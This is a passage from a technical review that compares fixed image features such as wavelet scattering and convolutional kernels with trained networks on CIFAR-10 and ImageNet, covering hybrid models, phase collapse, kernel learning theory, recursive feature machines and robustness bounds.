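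The anchors have to resemble real patches for this to work. With a single anchor z, the approximation is

k(p, q) ≈ k(p, z) k(z, q) / k(z, z).

If k(z, z) = 1 and p has a similarity of 0.2 to the anchor, the estimated similarity of p to itself is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, when it should be 1. For a patch close to the anchor, the estimate is nearly exact. Random cosines approximate a kernel without anchors. Tu and colleagues compared the two approaches on CIFAR-10, using whole training images as anchors and each image's 4,096 patch features as input. With enough passes through the data, anchors gave a lower error rate than the same number of random cosines, but the fit took longer to converge.

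### The same classifiers without image statistics

Thiry and colleagues put together the accuracies of several classifiers with and without the step that depends on the training images.

| Classifier | Data-independent | Gain from data | With data | What it takes from the images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional kernel, 5 layers (Shankar and colleagues) | 77.7% | 8.1 | 85.8% | whitening |
| SimplePatch, 1 layer | 78.6% | 8.1 | 86.7% | patches |
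| Convolutional kernel network, 2 layers | 81.1% | 5.1 | 86.2% | patches |
| Neural kernel (Li and colleagues) | 82.2% | 6.7 | 88.9% | patches |

Some rows are weaker evidence than others. The 81.1% comes from a private communication with Mairal. The data-independent version of SimplePatch replaces the dictionary with noise, but its 78.6% still depends slightly on the data if the images were whitened. All four comparisons are on CIFAR-10, so the gain on ImageNet is unknown.

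The best kernels in the table, with 89% to 91% accuracy, all include whitening or patches, so they are not purely analytic, and their lead over wavelets does not come from the theory of wide networks alone. The recursion for an infinitely wide network is an exact formula, but without the patches it gives only 82.2%, less than a point above the 81.5% that scattering features reach with a Gaussian SVM and no feature selection.

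Thiry and colleagues go further and conclude that kernel methods for images need to be data-driven and that depth matters less. Whether the methods need to be data-driven depends on what counts as good accuracy. Without image statistics, the four classifiers still reach 78% to 82%, about twice the 39.5% of a linear readout on pixels, so most of the improvement over pixels comes from the architecture. The claim about depth has some support, because a single layer of noise filters is slightly more accurate than the five-layer kernel without whitening. But SimplePatch was trained with random crops and flips, which added about 2 points, and the five-layer kernel was not. With equal training data, the deeper kernel might be slightly more accurate.

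Supporters of these kernels can rightly reply that neither labels nor gradient training shaped the features. A whitened kernel is therefore a fair baseline for measuring how much a network gains by fitting its features to labels. Whitening can also require little information, since the mean and covariance of 6 × 6 colour patches come to 5,994 distinct numbers. The test with ImageNet patches suggests that almost any large collection of photographs would give suitable values, so someone could publish them once and treat them as constants.

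The reply is weaker for large dictionaries and for whitening whole images. A dictionary of 60,000 patches contains about 6.5 million numbers copied from training photographs, and the covariance matrix of a whole CIFAR image has 4.7 million distinct entries. These kernels use no labels, but computing their features requires the training images, or the numbers taken from them, in addition to the published formula.

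## How much must be learned to match a trained network?

A network whose only spatial filters are wavelets can match ResNet-18 on ImageNet, but it still has to learn the matrices that mix channels (filtered versions of the image) between wavelet layers. Such networks are no longer fixed-feature classifiers. However, researchers added the learned parts to scattering one at a time, so the gain at each step shows what fixed features lack.

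### Learned layers on top of scattering

Oyallon and colleagues left the scattering transform unchanged and trained a network on its output. Their simplest version for ImageNet starts from 1,251 coefficients at each of 14 × 14 positions. Three learned layers, called 1 × 1 convolutions, mix the coefficients at each position separately, with the same weights everywhere. Fully connected layers then combine the positions.

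This network reached 57.0% top-1 and 79.6% top-5 accuracy, compared with 56.9% and 80.1% for AlexNet. A similar readout without the three mixing layers reached 42.0% top-1, so mixing the channels adds about 15 points. The network's accuracy is surprising because each position before the fully connected layers describes a patch only about 16 pixels wide, whereas AlexNet's second layer already covers 32 pixels.

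The first mixing layer is simple enough to examine because each of its inputs comes from a wavelet with a known angle. Oyallon and colleagues took the Fourier transform of the weights along the angles and set 80% of the resulting numbers to zero. Without retraining, accuracy fell by only about 2 points. Most of the energy was at low frequencies, so the weights change slowly from one angle to the next. The layer had therefore learned to ignore small local rotations. The inputs of the next two layers don't correspond to known angles, and it is unclear what those layers compute.

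A ResNet shortened to 10 layers does better than the 1 × 1 layers. On top of scattering with 8-pixel windows, it reached 68.7% top-1 accuracy and a top-5 error of 11.4%, compared with 68.9% and 11.2% for ResNet-18. The two networks are similar in size, with 12.8 and 11.7 million parameters. Wavelets can therefore replace the early layers of a ResNet, but this experiment provides little evidence about the later ones, because the shortened ResNet learns its own spatial filters.

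On CIFAR-10, the advantage depends on the number of training images. Oyallon and colleagues compared a wide ResNet on top of scattering with two ordinary networks:

| Training images | Scattering + wide ResNet | Wide ResNet | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 38.9% | 34.7% | 25.5% |
| 500 | 54.7% | 46.5% | 46.2% |
| 1,000 | 62.0% | 60.0% | 56.0% |
| 50,000 | 93.1% | 95.7% | 92.6% |

The lead at 1,000 images is within the margin of error, but the lead at 500 is clear. The hybrid also led on STL-10, a dataset of 96 × 96 photographs. With 1,000 training images, it reached 76.0% accuracy, compared with 70.1% for the best purely supervised network cited in the paper, which had used 4,000 further images to tune its settings.

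Oyallon and colleagues also tried to learn a substitute for scattering. They took a hybrid network with 91.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10, froze its later layers, and trained a five-layer network to replace the wavelets. The result came within one percentage point of the original's accuracy. This test favours scattering, since the later layers had adapted to it, but training did not produce a better replacement.

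### A single learned dictionary

Nobody could explain the three mixing layers mathematically, so Zarka and colleagues chose to replace them with one well-defined operation, sparse coding. It represents a list of numbers as a sum of a few patterns from a dictionary.

Write β for the scattering coefficients at one position, after a linear map has compressed them from 1,539 channels to 256. The dictionary D has 2,048 columns, each a pattern of 256 numbers with length 1. The code α gives each column a weight, and it solves the problem

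minimise ½‖Dα − β‖² + λ Σₘ αₘ, with every αₘ ≥ 0.

The first term penalises a poor description of β. The second penalises the ℓ1 norm of the weights, which is the sum of their absolute values, and makes most of the weights exactly zero. This is called an ℓ1 problem.

The network solves it by iterative thresholding. It starts with α = 0 and repeats the following step 12 times:

α ← ReLU(α + Dᵀ(β − Dα) − λₙ).

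Here β − Dα is the part of β that the code does not yet describe, and multiplying it by Dᵀ measures how well each column of D matches that part. The ReLU then keeps only the weights that exceed the threshold λₙ. The threshold starts high and shrinks by a constant factor with each repetition until it reaches λ. Each repetition has the form of a network layer, so gradient descent can adjust D and λ to reduce the classification error.

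For example, take three columns, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), and let β = (1.41, 1.41), which is twice the third column. As the threshold falls from 1.41 to 1, 0.71 and 0.5, the third weight grows from 0.59 to 1, 1.29 and 1.5, while the other two stay at zero. The final weight is 1.5 instead of 2 because of the penalty. If the threshold were 0.5 from the start, the first step would give the weights 0.91, 0.91 and 1.5, which are not sparse.

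The table shows top-1 accuracy on ImageNet, where AlexNet reaches 56.5%.

| Input to the readout | Linear readout | Two hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| Scattering coefficients | 26.1% | 42.0% |
| Sparse code α | 51.6% | 59.2% |
| Approximation Dα | – | 56.9% |
| Code with a separate matrix W | – | 62.8% |

The dictionary nearly doubles the accuracy of the linear readout and helps it more than two hidden layers do. Only about 80 of the 2,048 weights in a code (4%) are nonzero. The approximation Dα differs from β by about half of β's norm. (Zarka and colleagues describe this as nearly half the energy, but in squared values it is about a quarter.) Dα has the same 256 channels as β but is far easier to classify, so much of the benefit must come from discarding part of β. Removing the linear map before the dictionary, or replacing it with principal components computed without labels, lowered top-5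 accuracy by less than 2 points, while removing the sparse coding lowered it by almost 16.

For the last row of the table, Zarka and colleagues replaced Dᵀ in the repeated step with Wᵀ, where W is a second learned matrix that can differ from D. This raised top-1 accuracy by 3.6 points, but the output was no longer close to a solution of the ℓ1 problem. The modified algorithm is just a 12-layer network with shared weights, and nobody has a mathematical description of what it computes. Zarka and colleagues therefore kept W = D despite the lower accuracy.

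Even with W = D, the evidence that the network solves the ℓ1 problem is numerical. The convergence theorem requires the number of active columns times the largest overlap between two columns to be below 1/2. This product is about 60 for the learned dictionary, so the theorem does not apply. In practice, 12 steps reduced the relative squared error of the code to 0.02, compared with 0.23 and 0.45 for two standard algorithms.

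Knowing that a network solves a known problem also does not explain its dictionary. *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* (2026) separates the question of what algorithm a network performs from the question of what role its particular learned numbers play. One can interpret a sparse-coding network as performing sparse inference whatever its dictionary contains, but the second question is harder to answer.

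### Mixing channels at every scale

In these hybrids, the learned layers come after the scattering transform. Zarka, Guth and Mallat put learning inside the transform by inserting a learned matrix between successive layers of wavelets. The wavelets filter each channel separately, while the matrix forms weighted sums of the channels at each position. The next wavelets then filter these sums.

They then added a thresholding step at each scale. A second learned matrix expands the channels, a threshold sets small values to zero, and the transpose of the matrix restores the original number of channels. A formula sets the threshold, so training does not adjust it. All the networks in this table have a linear readout.

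| Network | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet top-1 | ImageNet top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattering | 72.3% | 27.0% | 45.9% |
| With learned mixing at every scale | 87.2% | 57.7% | 79.5% |
| With learned mixing and thresholding | 92.4% | 70.3% | 89.3% |
| Trained ResNet (20 layers for CIFAR-10, 18 for ImageNet) | 91.2% | 69.8% | 89.1% |

The mixing matrices alone double the top-1 accuracy on ImageNet and bring a linear readout to the level of AlexNet. With thresholding, the network is slightly more accurate than ResNet-18 and 13 points more accurate than the network of Oyallon and colleagues, which mixes channels only at the end. Zarka, Guth and Mallat conclude that learning has to happen at every scale.

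### Phase collapse

Their best network used both rectifiers and thresholds, so it was unclear which of the two mattered. Guth, Zarka and Mallat (2021), in *Phase Collapse in Neural Networks*, removed the thresholds. Each layer of their network computes

x_{j+1} = |Ψ P_j x_j|,

where P_j is a learned matrix that mixes channels, Ψ filters the result with fixed wavelets, and the bars stand for the modulus. They call the removal of the phase by the modulus a "phase collapse".

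With 11 such layers and a linear readout, the network reached 64.1% top-1 accuracy on ImageNet. Adding skip connections, which pass on the complex responses as well as their moduli, raised this to 69.9%, within 0.1 points of ResNet-18. The phase carries information about position, some of which is evidently useful for classification.

The network learns fewer kinds of things than a ResNet, but it has many more parameters. It has 62.8 million on ImageNet, more than five times as many as ResNet-18, and 83.1 million on CIFAR-10, about 300 times as many as ResNet-20. The mixing matrices are very large because the wavelets multiply the number of channels and the skip connections then double it.

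Guth, Zarka and Mallat tested whether removing the phase was essential by replacing the modulus with a soft threshold. The soft threshold subtracts a learned amount from the strength of each response, sets the response to zero if the result is negative, and keeps the phase unchanged. They also tried three other functions that change the strength but keep the phase.

| Nonlinear step | CIFAR-10, no skip connections | CIFAR-10, skip connections |
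|---|---|---|
| Modulus | 88.3% | 92.3% |
| Soft threshold | 63.3% | 77.5% |
| Other phase-preserving functions | 59.3–61.5% | 80.5–83.0% |

Without skip connections, the thresholding network is less accurate than plain scattering, which reaches 72.3% with no learned mixing at all.

Guth, Zarka and Mallat explain this by noting that a small shift of the image rotates the phase of a wavelet response and leaves its strength almost unchanged. If the images of a class are equally likely to appear in any of several slightly shifted positions, their responses point in all directions of the complex plane and average to zero. Suppose a wavelet responds with strength 3 to one class and strength 1 to another. Both averages are zero, so a linear readout cannot use them to tell the classes apart. Taking the modulus before averaging makes the averages 3 and 1. A soft threshold of 0.5 reduces the strengths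 to 2.5 and 0.5, but both averages are still zero.

The effect also appears without wavelets. Guth, Zarka and Mallat repeated the test on ImageNet with a ResNet-18 without biases, where the sign of a number corresponds to the phase. Top-1 accuracy was 67.4% with the ReLU, 64.7% with the absolute value, which discards the sign, and 50.0% with a soft threshold, which keeps it. A ReLU network can also approximate a modulus by adding the rectified responses of four copies of a filter at different phases.

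On a conference poster, Guth and Zarka (2022) describe phase collapses as necessary and sufficient for separating the classes linearly. The accuracy of 69.9% supports the claim that they are sufficient, at least to reach the level of ResNet-18. The claim that they are necessary is too strong, because Guth and Zarka tested only a handful of alternatives, and a ResNet with soft thresholds still classified half of the ImageNet photographs correctly.

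Discarding the phase also suits classification better than tasks that need an output for every pixel. Sharp changes of phase mark edges, which the output of such a task has to reproduce. *Phase-Aware Wavelet-Based-Scattering Encoder-Decoder for Dense Predictions* (2026) reports that keeping the phase improved its results by 1.03 decibels, while a learned gating mechanism added only 0.02.

### Tuned wavelets and random filters

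Training can also adjust the wavelets slightly. *Parametric Scattering Networks* tunes a few parameters of the Morlet wavelets, such as their orientation and width, but keeps their general shape. The method did best with little training data. For object recognition, the wavelets became thinner, which makes them more sensitive to edges. The features remained about as stable under deformation as before. *Bottom-Up Scattering Information Perception Network for SAR target recognition* (2025) applies the same idea to radar images, with four adjustable parameters.

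Random filters can also work if the network learns how to mix them. Gavrikov and Keuper (2023), in *The Power of Linear Combinations*, froze the spatial filters of standard networks at their random starting values and trained everything else. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 and three other networks lost only 1.6 to 1.9 points of accuracy, while other designs lost at least 16. On ImageNet, accuracy fell by 3.2 to 8.2 points for most networks but by 35.3 for ResNet-18.

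The networks that lost little accuracy have a 1 × 1 convolution after each spatial one. Convolution is linear, so adding the outputs of two filters f₁ and f₂ with weights a and b is the same as applying the single filter a f₁ + b f₂. A 3 × 3 filter has nine values, so weighted sums of nine random filters can almost always produce any other filter. In practice, normalisation and activation functions between the layers break this equivalence. When Gavrikov and Keuper removed these and used 128 random filters per output channel, a ResNet-20 with frozen filters reached 91.9% on CIFAR-10, compared with 91.6% for the ordinary version. A similar test on ImageNet did not quite reach the accuracy of the ordinary network.

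This is weaker evidence against learning spatial filters than it seems, because the mixing layer builds new spatial filters out of the random ones. The phase-collapse network without skip connections mixes before applying the wavelets and takes the modulus immediately after them, so every layer uses the wavelets unchanged. Skip connections relax this restriction, since the next matrix can add up wavelet responses before any modulus acts on them. The rectifiers of Zarka, Guth and Mallat allow the same thing, because ReLU(u) − ReLU(−u) = u. The strictest test of fixed spatial filters is therefore the network without skip connections, which reaches 64.1%, about 6 points below ResNet-18.

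### Random weights with learned covariances

The mixing matrices contain tens of millions of numbers, and not all of them need to have particular values. Guth, Ménard and colleagues (2023), in *A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes*, propose that each row of a trained matrix is a random draw from a distribution that training has shaped. In the simplest version the distribution is Gaussian, so its covariance matrix C_j describes layer j completely. The weights of the layer are then

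W_j = G_j C_j^{1/2},

where G_j contains independent standard normal numbers. If C_j is the identity matrix, this is an ordinary layer of random features. Training changes C_j so that the random weights are large in some directions and small in others.

They tested this on CIFAR-10 with a learned scattering network of seven hidden layers:

1. Train the network and estimate the covariance of each layer's weights.
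2. Draw new random weights for the first layer with the estimated covariance.
3. Find the rotation that best aligns the new layer's features with the original ones. New random weights produce roughly a rotated copy of the old features.
4. Rotate the next layer's covariance to match, draw its weights, and continue through the network.

The trained network was 92% accurate. At the largest width tested, the redrawn network reached 85% with the original readout and 89% with a retrained one. Most of what this network had learned was therefore in the covariances rather than in individual weights. Gradient descent had stretched the initial random weights along certain directions and otherwise left them nearly unchanged.

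Guth, Ménard and colleagues point out that the 89% is well above the 83% of most classifiers with fixed hierarchical kernels, but that the kernel of Shankar and colleagues reaches 90% without learned features. So on CIFAR-10, covariances learned from labels are not clearly better than whitening combined with an infinitely wide network.

The model also failed on ImageNet, where Gaussian weights described the trained network poorly at the widths used in practice. Guth, Ménard and colleagues suggest that harder tasks need wider networks before the approximation holds. They add that individual units in ImageNet networks sometimes specialise in recognisable things, which a single Gaussian distribution would not produce. For networks that do fit the model, *Asymptotics of Learning with Deep Structured (Random) Features* (2024) develops a theory, based partly on a conjecture, that relates the test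 error to covariances of this kind.

### Which part needs labels?

The mixing matrices are the best candidate for what must be learned, since fixed wavelets can do most of the spatial filtering and the networks do not need learned thresholds. But labels seem to matter more for some layers and directions than for others. In a smaller scattering network with layers 128 channels wide, Guth, Ménard and colleagues found that only about 30 directions in a layer's weights contributed to accuracy. On ImageNet, the number of important directions grew with depth, from about 10 to 60.

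They then asked whether one could find these directions without labels. For several layers of the CIFAR-10 network, they restricted the trained weights to the leading principal components of the layer's input, which depend only on the images and the earlier layers. This worked almost as well as using the best directions in the early layers but less well in deeper ones, so the labels seem to matter most there. Both the weights and the inputs came from a network trained with labels, so the test does not show that one could build the early layers without them. The result is consistent with the success of whitening and image patches, which use similar statistics in a single layer.

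It is still unclear what the deeper matrices compute. Guth, Zarka and Mallat suggest that the goal of the mixing is to find combinations of channels that are sparse for some classes and not for others, but this does not identify particular combinations. In 2022, Guth and Zarka listed the analysis of these matrices as ongoing work, with the partial aim of needing fewer parameters. *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* has the related aim of matching learned parameters to the steps of an explicit algorithm. Its case study is on textures, which scattering already classifies well with no learned mixing.

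## Why do fixed features fall behind trained ones?

A fixed kernel determines which patterns are easy to learn, whatever the labels are. If the labels depend on patterns that the kernel gives little weight, it needs far more examples than a network that can adjust its features. Images are easier for kernels than the worst cases in the theory, which helps explain why the gap on CIFAR-10 is only a few points. Some of that gap comes from data augmentation and has little to do with features.

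### Strong and weak directions

A theorem of Mercer splits a kernel into a sum of separate patterns:

k(x, x′) = Σⱼ λⱼ ψⱼ(x) ψⱼ(x′).

Each eigenfunction ψⱼ assigns a number to every image, such as how much brighter the top is than the bottom. Different eigenfunctions are uncorrelated across images. The eigenvalue λⱼ sets how much ψⱼ contributes to the kernel, whose features are √λⱼ ψⱼ(x). When λⱼ is small, the feature has small values, and the readout can use it only by giving it a large weight.

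Gradient descent fits each pattern j at its own rate, λⱼ. According to *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks*, after training for a time t, the predictor contains roughly a fraction 1 − e^(−λⱼt) of pattern j. In kernel regression, a larger penalty has a similar effect to training for less time.

Take a kernel with two directions, whose eigenvalues are 1 and 0.01. At t = 5 it has fitted 99.3% of the strong pattern and 4.9% of the weak one. The error then depends on how the labels divide between the two:

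| Labels' energy in the strong direction | In the weak direction | Squared error left at t = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 9% |
| 10% | 90% | 81% |

Training until t = 300 would recover 95% of the weak pattern too. But a real kernel has very many weak directions, and fitting them also fits the noise in the labels. With n training examples, each fully fitted direction adds an error of about 1/n times the noise variance, so fitting 10,000 directions with 50,000 examples adds a fifth of the noise variance. As a rule of thumb, P examples are enough to learn the top P eigenfunctions, up to a constant factor (Favero, 2025, *The Physics of Data and Tasks*).

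Even when the eigenvalues of two kernels shrink equally fast, the error can fall faster for the kernel whose eigenfunctions better match the labels. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* compares two such kernels on learning one full sine wave on an interval from n training examples. The wave is an eigenfunction of the first kernel, and the error falls like 1/n. For the second kernel, the wave is spread over infinitely many eigenfunctions, and the error falls like 1/n^0.75. Cutting the error to a tenth takes 10 times as many examples with the first kernel and about 22 times as many with the second.

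### Labels that depend on a few directions

The mismatch can be much worse in high dimensions. Rotation-invariant kernels, such as the Gaussian kernel and the NTK of a fully connected network, give the same similarities when all inputs are rotated together in pixel space. They cannot favour one direction in that space over another, so they must spread their weight across all of them.

The standard result assumes that inputs are spread uniformly over a sphere in d dimensions, with d large, and that the kernel is smooth and depends only on the inner product. The basic polynomial patterns of degree ℓ then share one eigenvalue, and there are about d^ℓ of them, ignoring constants. With n = d^γ examples, where γ is not a whole number, kernel regression learns the part of the target function with degree at most γ and essentially nothing of the rest. No other weighted sum of similarities to the training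 points does better.

A trained network can need far fewer examples than a kernel method if the target depends on only a few directions. Suppose the target is a single neuron, σ(w·x), with an unknown direction w in d dimensions. *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?* (Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues, 2020) cites proofs that a network with one hidden neuron learns this target from about d log d examples, while the kernel method's error stays above some positive constant even if the number of examples grows as any fixed power of d.

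The first step of gradient descent moves a network's hidden weights roughly along the average of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label. If the labels tend to rise along a direction w, this average points roughly along w because the other directions cancel out, and this is how the network finds w. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* reviews a proof that, for Gaussian inputs and some targets that depend on one direction, one large step followed by a linear fit on the new features beats the best possible result for a rotation-invariant kernel.

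### How far images fit the assumptions

CIFAR images do not behave like points spread evenly over a sphere. If they did, a rotation-invariant kernel should learn only the linear part of the labels, because each image has 3,072 numbers and 50,000 examples correspond to γ of about 1.35. But the fully connected kernel of Lee and colleagues reached 58.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 39.5% for a linear readout on pixels, so it clearly learns more than linear patterns. This is a rough check because the theorem concerns the limit of large d.

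Ghorbani and colleagues explain this by the uneven spread of images in pixel space. Most of the variation in photographs is at low spatial frequencies, in broad patches of light and dark, and the labels depend mostly on the same frequencies. In their model, the labels depend only on d₀ signal directions, in which the inputs vary r times as much as in the others. The number of examples a kernel needs is then governed by an effective dimension,

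d_eff = max(d₀, d/r²),

which takes the place of d. With d = 3,072, d₀ = 50 and r = 10, for example, the effective dimension is 50. Learning quadratic patterns then takes on the order of 50² = 2,500 examples instead of 3,072², or 9.4 million.

Under this model, kernels should lose accuracy if the unimportant directions vary as much as the important ones. Ghorbani and colleagues tested this on Fashion-MNIST by adding noise to the high frequencies of both training and test images. On the original images, a two-layer network, random features, the tangent model and exact kernels had similar accuracies. As the noise increased, all the fixed-feature methods lost accuracy quickly, while the network lost much less. The experiment is good evidence for the explanation because it changed the images but kept the same labels and classifiers.

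Ghorbani and colleagues call the model highly stylised and point out that the simple structure of real images is nonlinear. An edge can appear anywhere in an image, so no fixed set of 50 directions in pixel space contains all edges. Favero adds that models of this kind do not explain why depth helps or why trained networks develop a hierarchy of features. The theorem also does not cover convolutional kernels, which are not rotation-invariant because they treat neighbouring pixels differently from distant ones.

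### Locality and hierarchy

Convolutional kernels need fewer examples mainly because they compare small patches. If all we know about a function is that it has no sudden jumps, the error can fall as slowly as P^(−1/d), where P is the number of examples and d is the number of input dimensions. Halving the error then takes 2^d times as many examples, which is 512 times as many for a grey 3 × 3 patch and an impossible number for a whole image. If the target is a sum of functions of small patches, a kernel built from patches at least as large can learn each function separately. Favero shows that the exponent then depends on the size of the kernel's patches, not the size of the image.

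Sharing filters across positions helps less than locality does. In Favero's analysis of one-layer convolutional kernels, the exponent that describes how fast error falls as the data grows depends on locality, not translation invariance. Favero also cites a proof that building in a group of symmetries can reduce the number of examples needed by a factor equal to the size of the group. For a CIFAR image with 1,024 shifts, that is a large reduction, but it is a constant factor and does not change the exponent.

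Deep convolutional kernels are more flexible because their eigenfunctions cover several spatial scales. If the labels depend only on small neighbourhoods, the size of those neighbourhoods determines how fast the error falls, even if the kernel covers the entire image. Pixels near the centre of the region that a unit covers also have more weight than pixels at the edge, because they can influence the output by many more paths through the layers. This makes fine local detail easier to learn than fine patterns spread over the whole image.

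These kernels have a hierarchical architecture, but they do not learn hierarchical functions efficiently. Favero generated targets from the kernel of a deep convolutional network and fitted them with the same kernel, which is the best possible predictor in that setting. When the targets involved nonlinear combinations of distant pixels, the number of examples needed still grew exponentially with the size of the input. This may be why extra layers helped trained networks more than kernels in the experiments of Arora and colleagues. It may also contribute to the low accuracy of fixed features on ImageNet, where the parts of an object are often far apart, although nobody has measured how much classifying ImageNet depends on such combinations.

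### The feature-learning gap

Göring, London and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, measure the advantage of learned features directly. They define the feature-learning gap at m training examples as

Δ(m) = (test error of the network's NTK) − (test error of the trained network).

One study computed learning curves for a network and a kernel on two artificial tasks and CIFAR-10. The first artificial target is a polynomial in three hidden directions of a 20-dimensional input. The second is a "staircase" function of 8 of 30 inputs. It is a sum of products such as z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃, where each term adds at least one new input to those before it, so a network can find the inputs one after another. On both artificial tasks, the network's error fell orders of magnitude below the kernel's after about 1,000 examples.

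In one CIFAR-10 experiment, a wide ResNet and a kernel performed almost equally well with up to about 10,000 training examples. The ResNet was trained for 200 passes with the squared error, and the listed settings include no data augmentation. The result fits the idea that the patterns the kernel learns most easily already match image labels fairly well. However, the number of examples a network needs to outperform a kernel depends on how well the network is trained. In Shankar and colleagues' tests, 1,280 images were enough for a network with batch normalisation to do much better than a convolutional neural tangent kernel (CNTK).

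Göring and colleagues also argue that the amount of feature learning does not determine how well a network generalises. A common measure of feature learning is how much the NTK changes during training. They trained networks on true labels and on randomly shuffled ones, from which nothing useful can be learned. On CIFAR-10, the NTK changed by about the same amount in both cases. On the staircase task, it changed more for true labels once there were about 3,000 examples. But multiplying the network's output by 100 lets it fit the labels with smaller changes to its weights. Doing this removed the difference and barely changed the test error.

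This is a criticism of the measures more than evidence that features are unimportant. A network can change its features a great deal to memorise random labels, so a useful measure should track whether the change brings the features closer to the true pattern. Göring and colleagues measured how well the leading eigenfunctions of the last layer described the true staircase function, and the result followed the test error closely. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* reports a similar measurement for a three-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10. During training, a growing share of the labels' energy moved into the strongest directions of the network's features.

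### Recursive feature machines

If fixed directions are the problem, a kernel that can adjust them should do better. The recursive feature machine, introduced in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (2022), does this without a neural network:

1. Fit kernel regression with an ordinary kernel.
2. At each training example, compute the gradient of the predictor, which shows how much the output changes with each input value.
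3. Multiply each gradient by its own transpose to get a matrix, and average these matrices over the examples. Call the result M.
4. Replace every inner product x·z in the kernel with xᵀMz, and repeat from step 1.

Suppose the first fit is f(x) = 3x₁ + 0.1x₂. Its gradient is (3, 0.1) everywhere, so the diagonal entries of M are 9 and 0.01. In the next round, a difference of 1 in x₁, which affected the output more, adds 900 times as much to the squared distance between two inputs as the same difference in x₂.

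For images, *Mechanism of feature learning in convolutional neural networks* (Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2023) computes the gradients with respect to patches, so M is a 27 × 27 matrix for 3 × 3 colour patches. On CIFAR-10 and on photographs of house numbers, the learned matrix acted as an edge detector. In every layer of a trained AlexNet, the covariance of the filters had a correlation above 0.9 with the matrix of averaged gradients. *The Features at Convergence Theorem* (Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues, 2025) partly explains this correlation. It derives an exact formula for the filter covariance of any network trained to convergence with weight decay, and shows that the covariance usually resembles the averaged gradients, but it also constructs cases where the two are almost unrelated.

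A deep version, which learns one such matrix per layer, was more accurate than the CNTK on several standard image datasets, by a margin Beaglehole and colleagues call sizable. It was also better at finding a small signal in a noisy image, a task on which fixed convolutional kernels do much worse than networks. The noise in this task resembles the clutter that Zarka and colleagues blame for the weakness of scattering on photographs. But comparisons with an unwhitened kernel may overstate the value of labels, because whitening also strengthens edges and doesn't need labels.

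The gains are small on data without spatial structure. Over 120 tabular datasets, Boix-Adsera and colleagues report an average accuracy of 85.1% for the recursive feature machine and 83.7% for the same Laplace kernel without adaptation. Pasternak (2025), in *K-Inverse-RFM*, found that the recursive feature machine trails networks on modular arithmetic when some training labels are wrong or some kinds of example are rare, and that transforming the training labels closes some or all of the gap.

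### Kernels of networks that learn features

*Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks* (Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2025) starts from the networks instead. Whether an infinitely wide network learns features depends on the scale of its output. Under the NTK scaling, tiny changes to the weights are enough to fit the labels. Dividing the output by a further factor of √N, where N is the width, means the weights have to move much more, so the features change even at infinite width.

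With weight decay, the trained network is still a kernel predictor, but its kernel depends on the labels. In the simplest case, a deep linear network on whitened inputs, training with noise changes the kernel only in the direction of the labels. In the two-direction example, this corresponds to raising the eigenvalue of the direction needed to predict the labels.

When telling aeroplanes from cars in CIFAR-10, the adaptive kernels had a lower test loss than the fixed ones except at small sample sizes, where adapting to few examples can cause overfitting. They closely matched trained two-layer networks with 5,000 hidden units, so adaptation accounted for essentially all of the difference between the fixed kernel and the network in this setting. But these networks are small and the task has only two classes. The adaptive kernels also take a lot of computation, because the similarities in each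 layer depend on those in the other layers and on the labels. Lauditi and colleagues leave faster methods to future work.

The best evidence on all ten classes comes from the deep kernel machines of Milsom and colleagues, which adapt the similarities between images to the labels. They close about three points of the four-point gap between the best fixed kernel and a trained network. However, the fixed kernel had a different design and different training data, so adapting the similarities may not account for all of the improvement.

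### Augmentation, optimisation and width

Fixed directions explain only part of the gap on CIFAR-10. The best version of the matching network beat the ten-layer kernel of Shankar and colleagues by 6.2 points, but 2.6 of those points came from random crops and cutout, which take too much computation to use with the kernel.

The effect of optimisation is harder to separate from that of feature learning. Large learning rates and weight decay helped Lee and colleagues' networks but also let the features change, so the extra accuracy could come from better features, a better fit with the same features, or both.

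Finite width alone does not seem to be an advantage, since Lee and colleagues' basic networks without pooling did worse than their infinite-width counterparts. On the artificial tasks of Göring and colleagues, the number of examples networks needed to overtake the kernel did not depend on width once the networks were wide enough and their learning rates were scaled accordingly. Under the NTK scaling, finite width matters because it lets the features change, which the scaling of Lauditi and colleagues allows at any width.

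On ImageNet, the gap between fixed and trained features is so large that augmentation or optimiser settings are unlikely to explain it. In experiments by Zarka, Guth and Mallat, learning how to mix channels doubled the top-1 accuracy of a linear classifier, even though the wavelets stayed fixed.

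## What can be proved or inspected in a fixed-feature classifier?

With scattering features and a linear readout, we can calculate a lower bound on how much an image must change before its predicted class changes. We can also split each score exactly into contributions from individual features or from training images. However, the bound can be tiny, and the contributions are easy to misread.

### A guarantee against small changes

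Suppose the classifier assigns image x to class c. Its lead over another class d is

m_d(x) = s_c(x) − s_d(x) = (w_c − w_d) · Φ(x) + b_c − b_d.

Now add a perturbation δ to the pixels. The offsets stay the same, so the lead changes by (w_c − w_d) · (Φ(x + δ) − Φ(x)). An inner product is never larger than the product of the two lengths, and a non-expansive Φ moves by at most ‖δ‖. The lead therefore changes by at most ‖w_c − w_d‖ ‖δ‖, and class d cannot overtake class c as long as

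‖δ‖ < m_d(x) / ‖w_c − w_d‖.

The guaranteed radius of the image is the smallest of these values over all the other classes. In the earlier staircase and fence example, w = (0.8, −0.6) has length 1 and the new image scores 1.8. If the two edge measurements were non-expansive, no perturbation shorter than 1.8 could change the classifier's label from staircase to fence.

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, applied the same argument to large trained networks to bound the perturbations that can fool them. For a network whose scores change by at most L times the change in the input, *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of networks built to have a small L, gives the radius as m/(L√2), where m is the lead over the runner-up. A large lead is evidence of robustness only if L is known and small. The scattering transform has a Lipschitz constant of 1 by design, so only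 the weights of the readout need to be measured.

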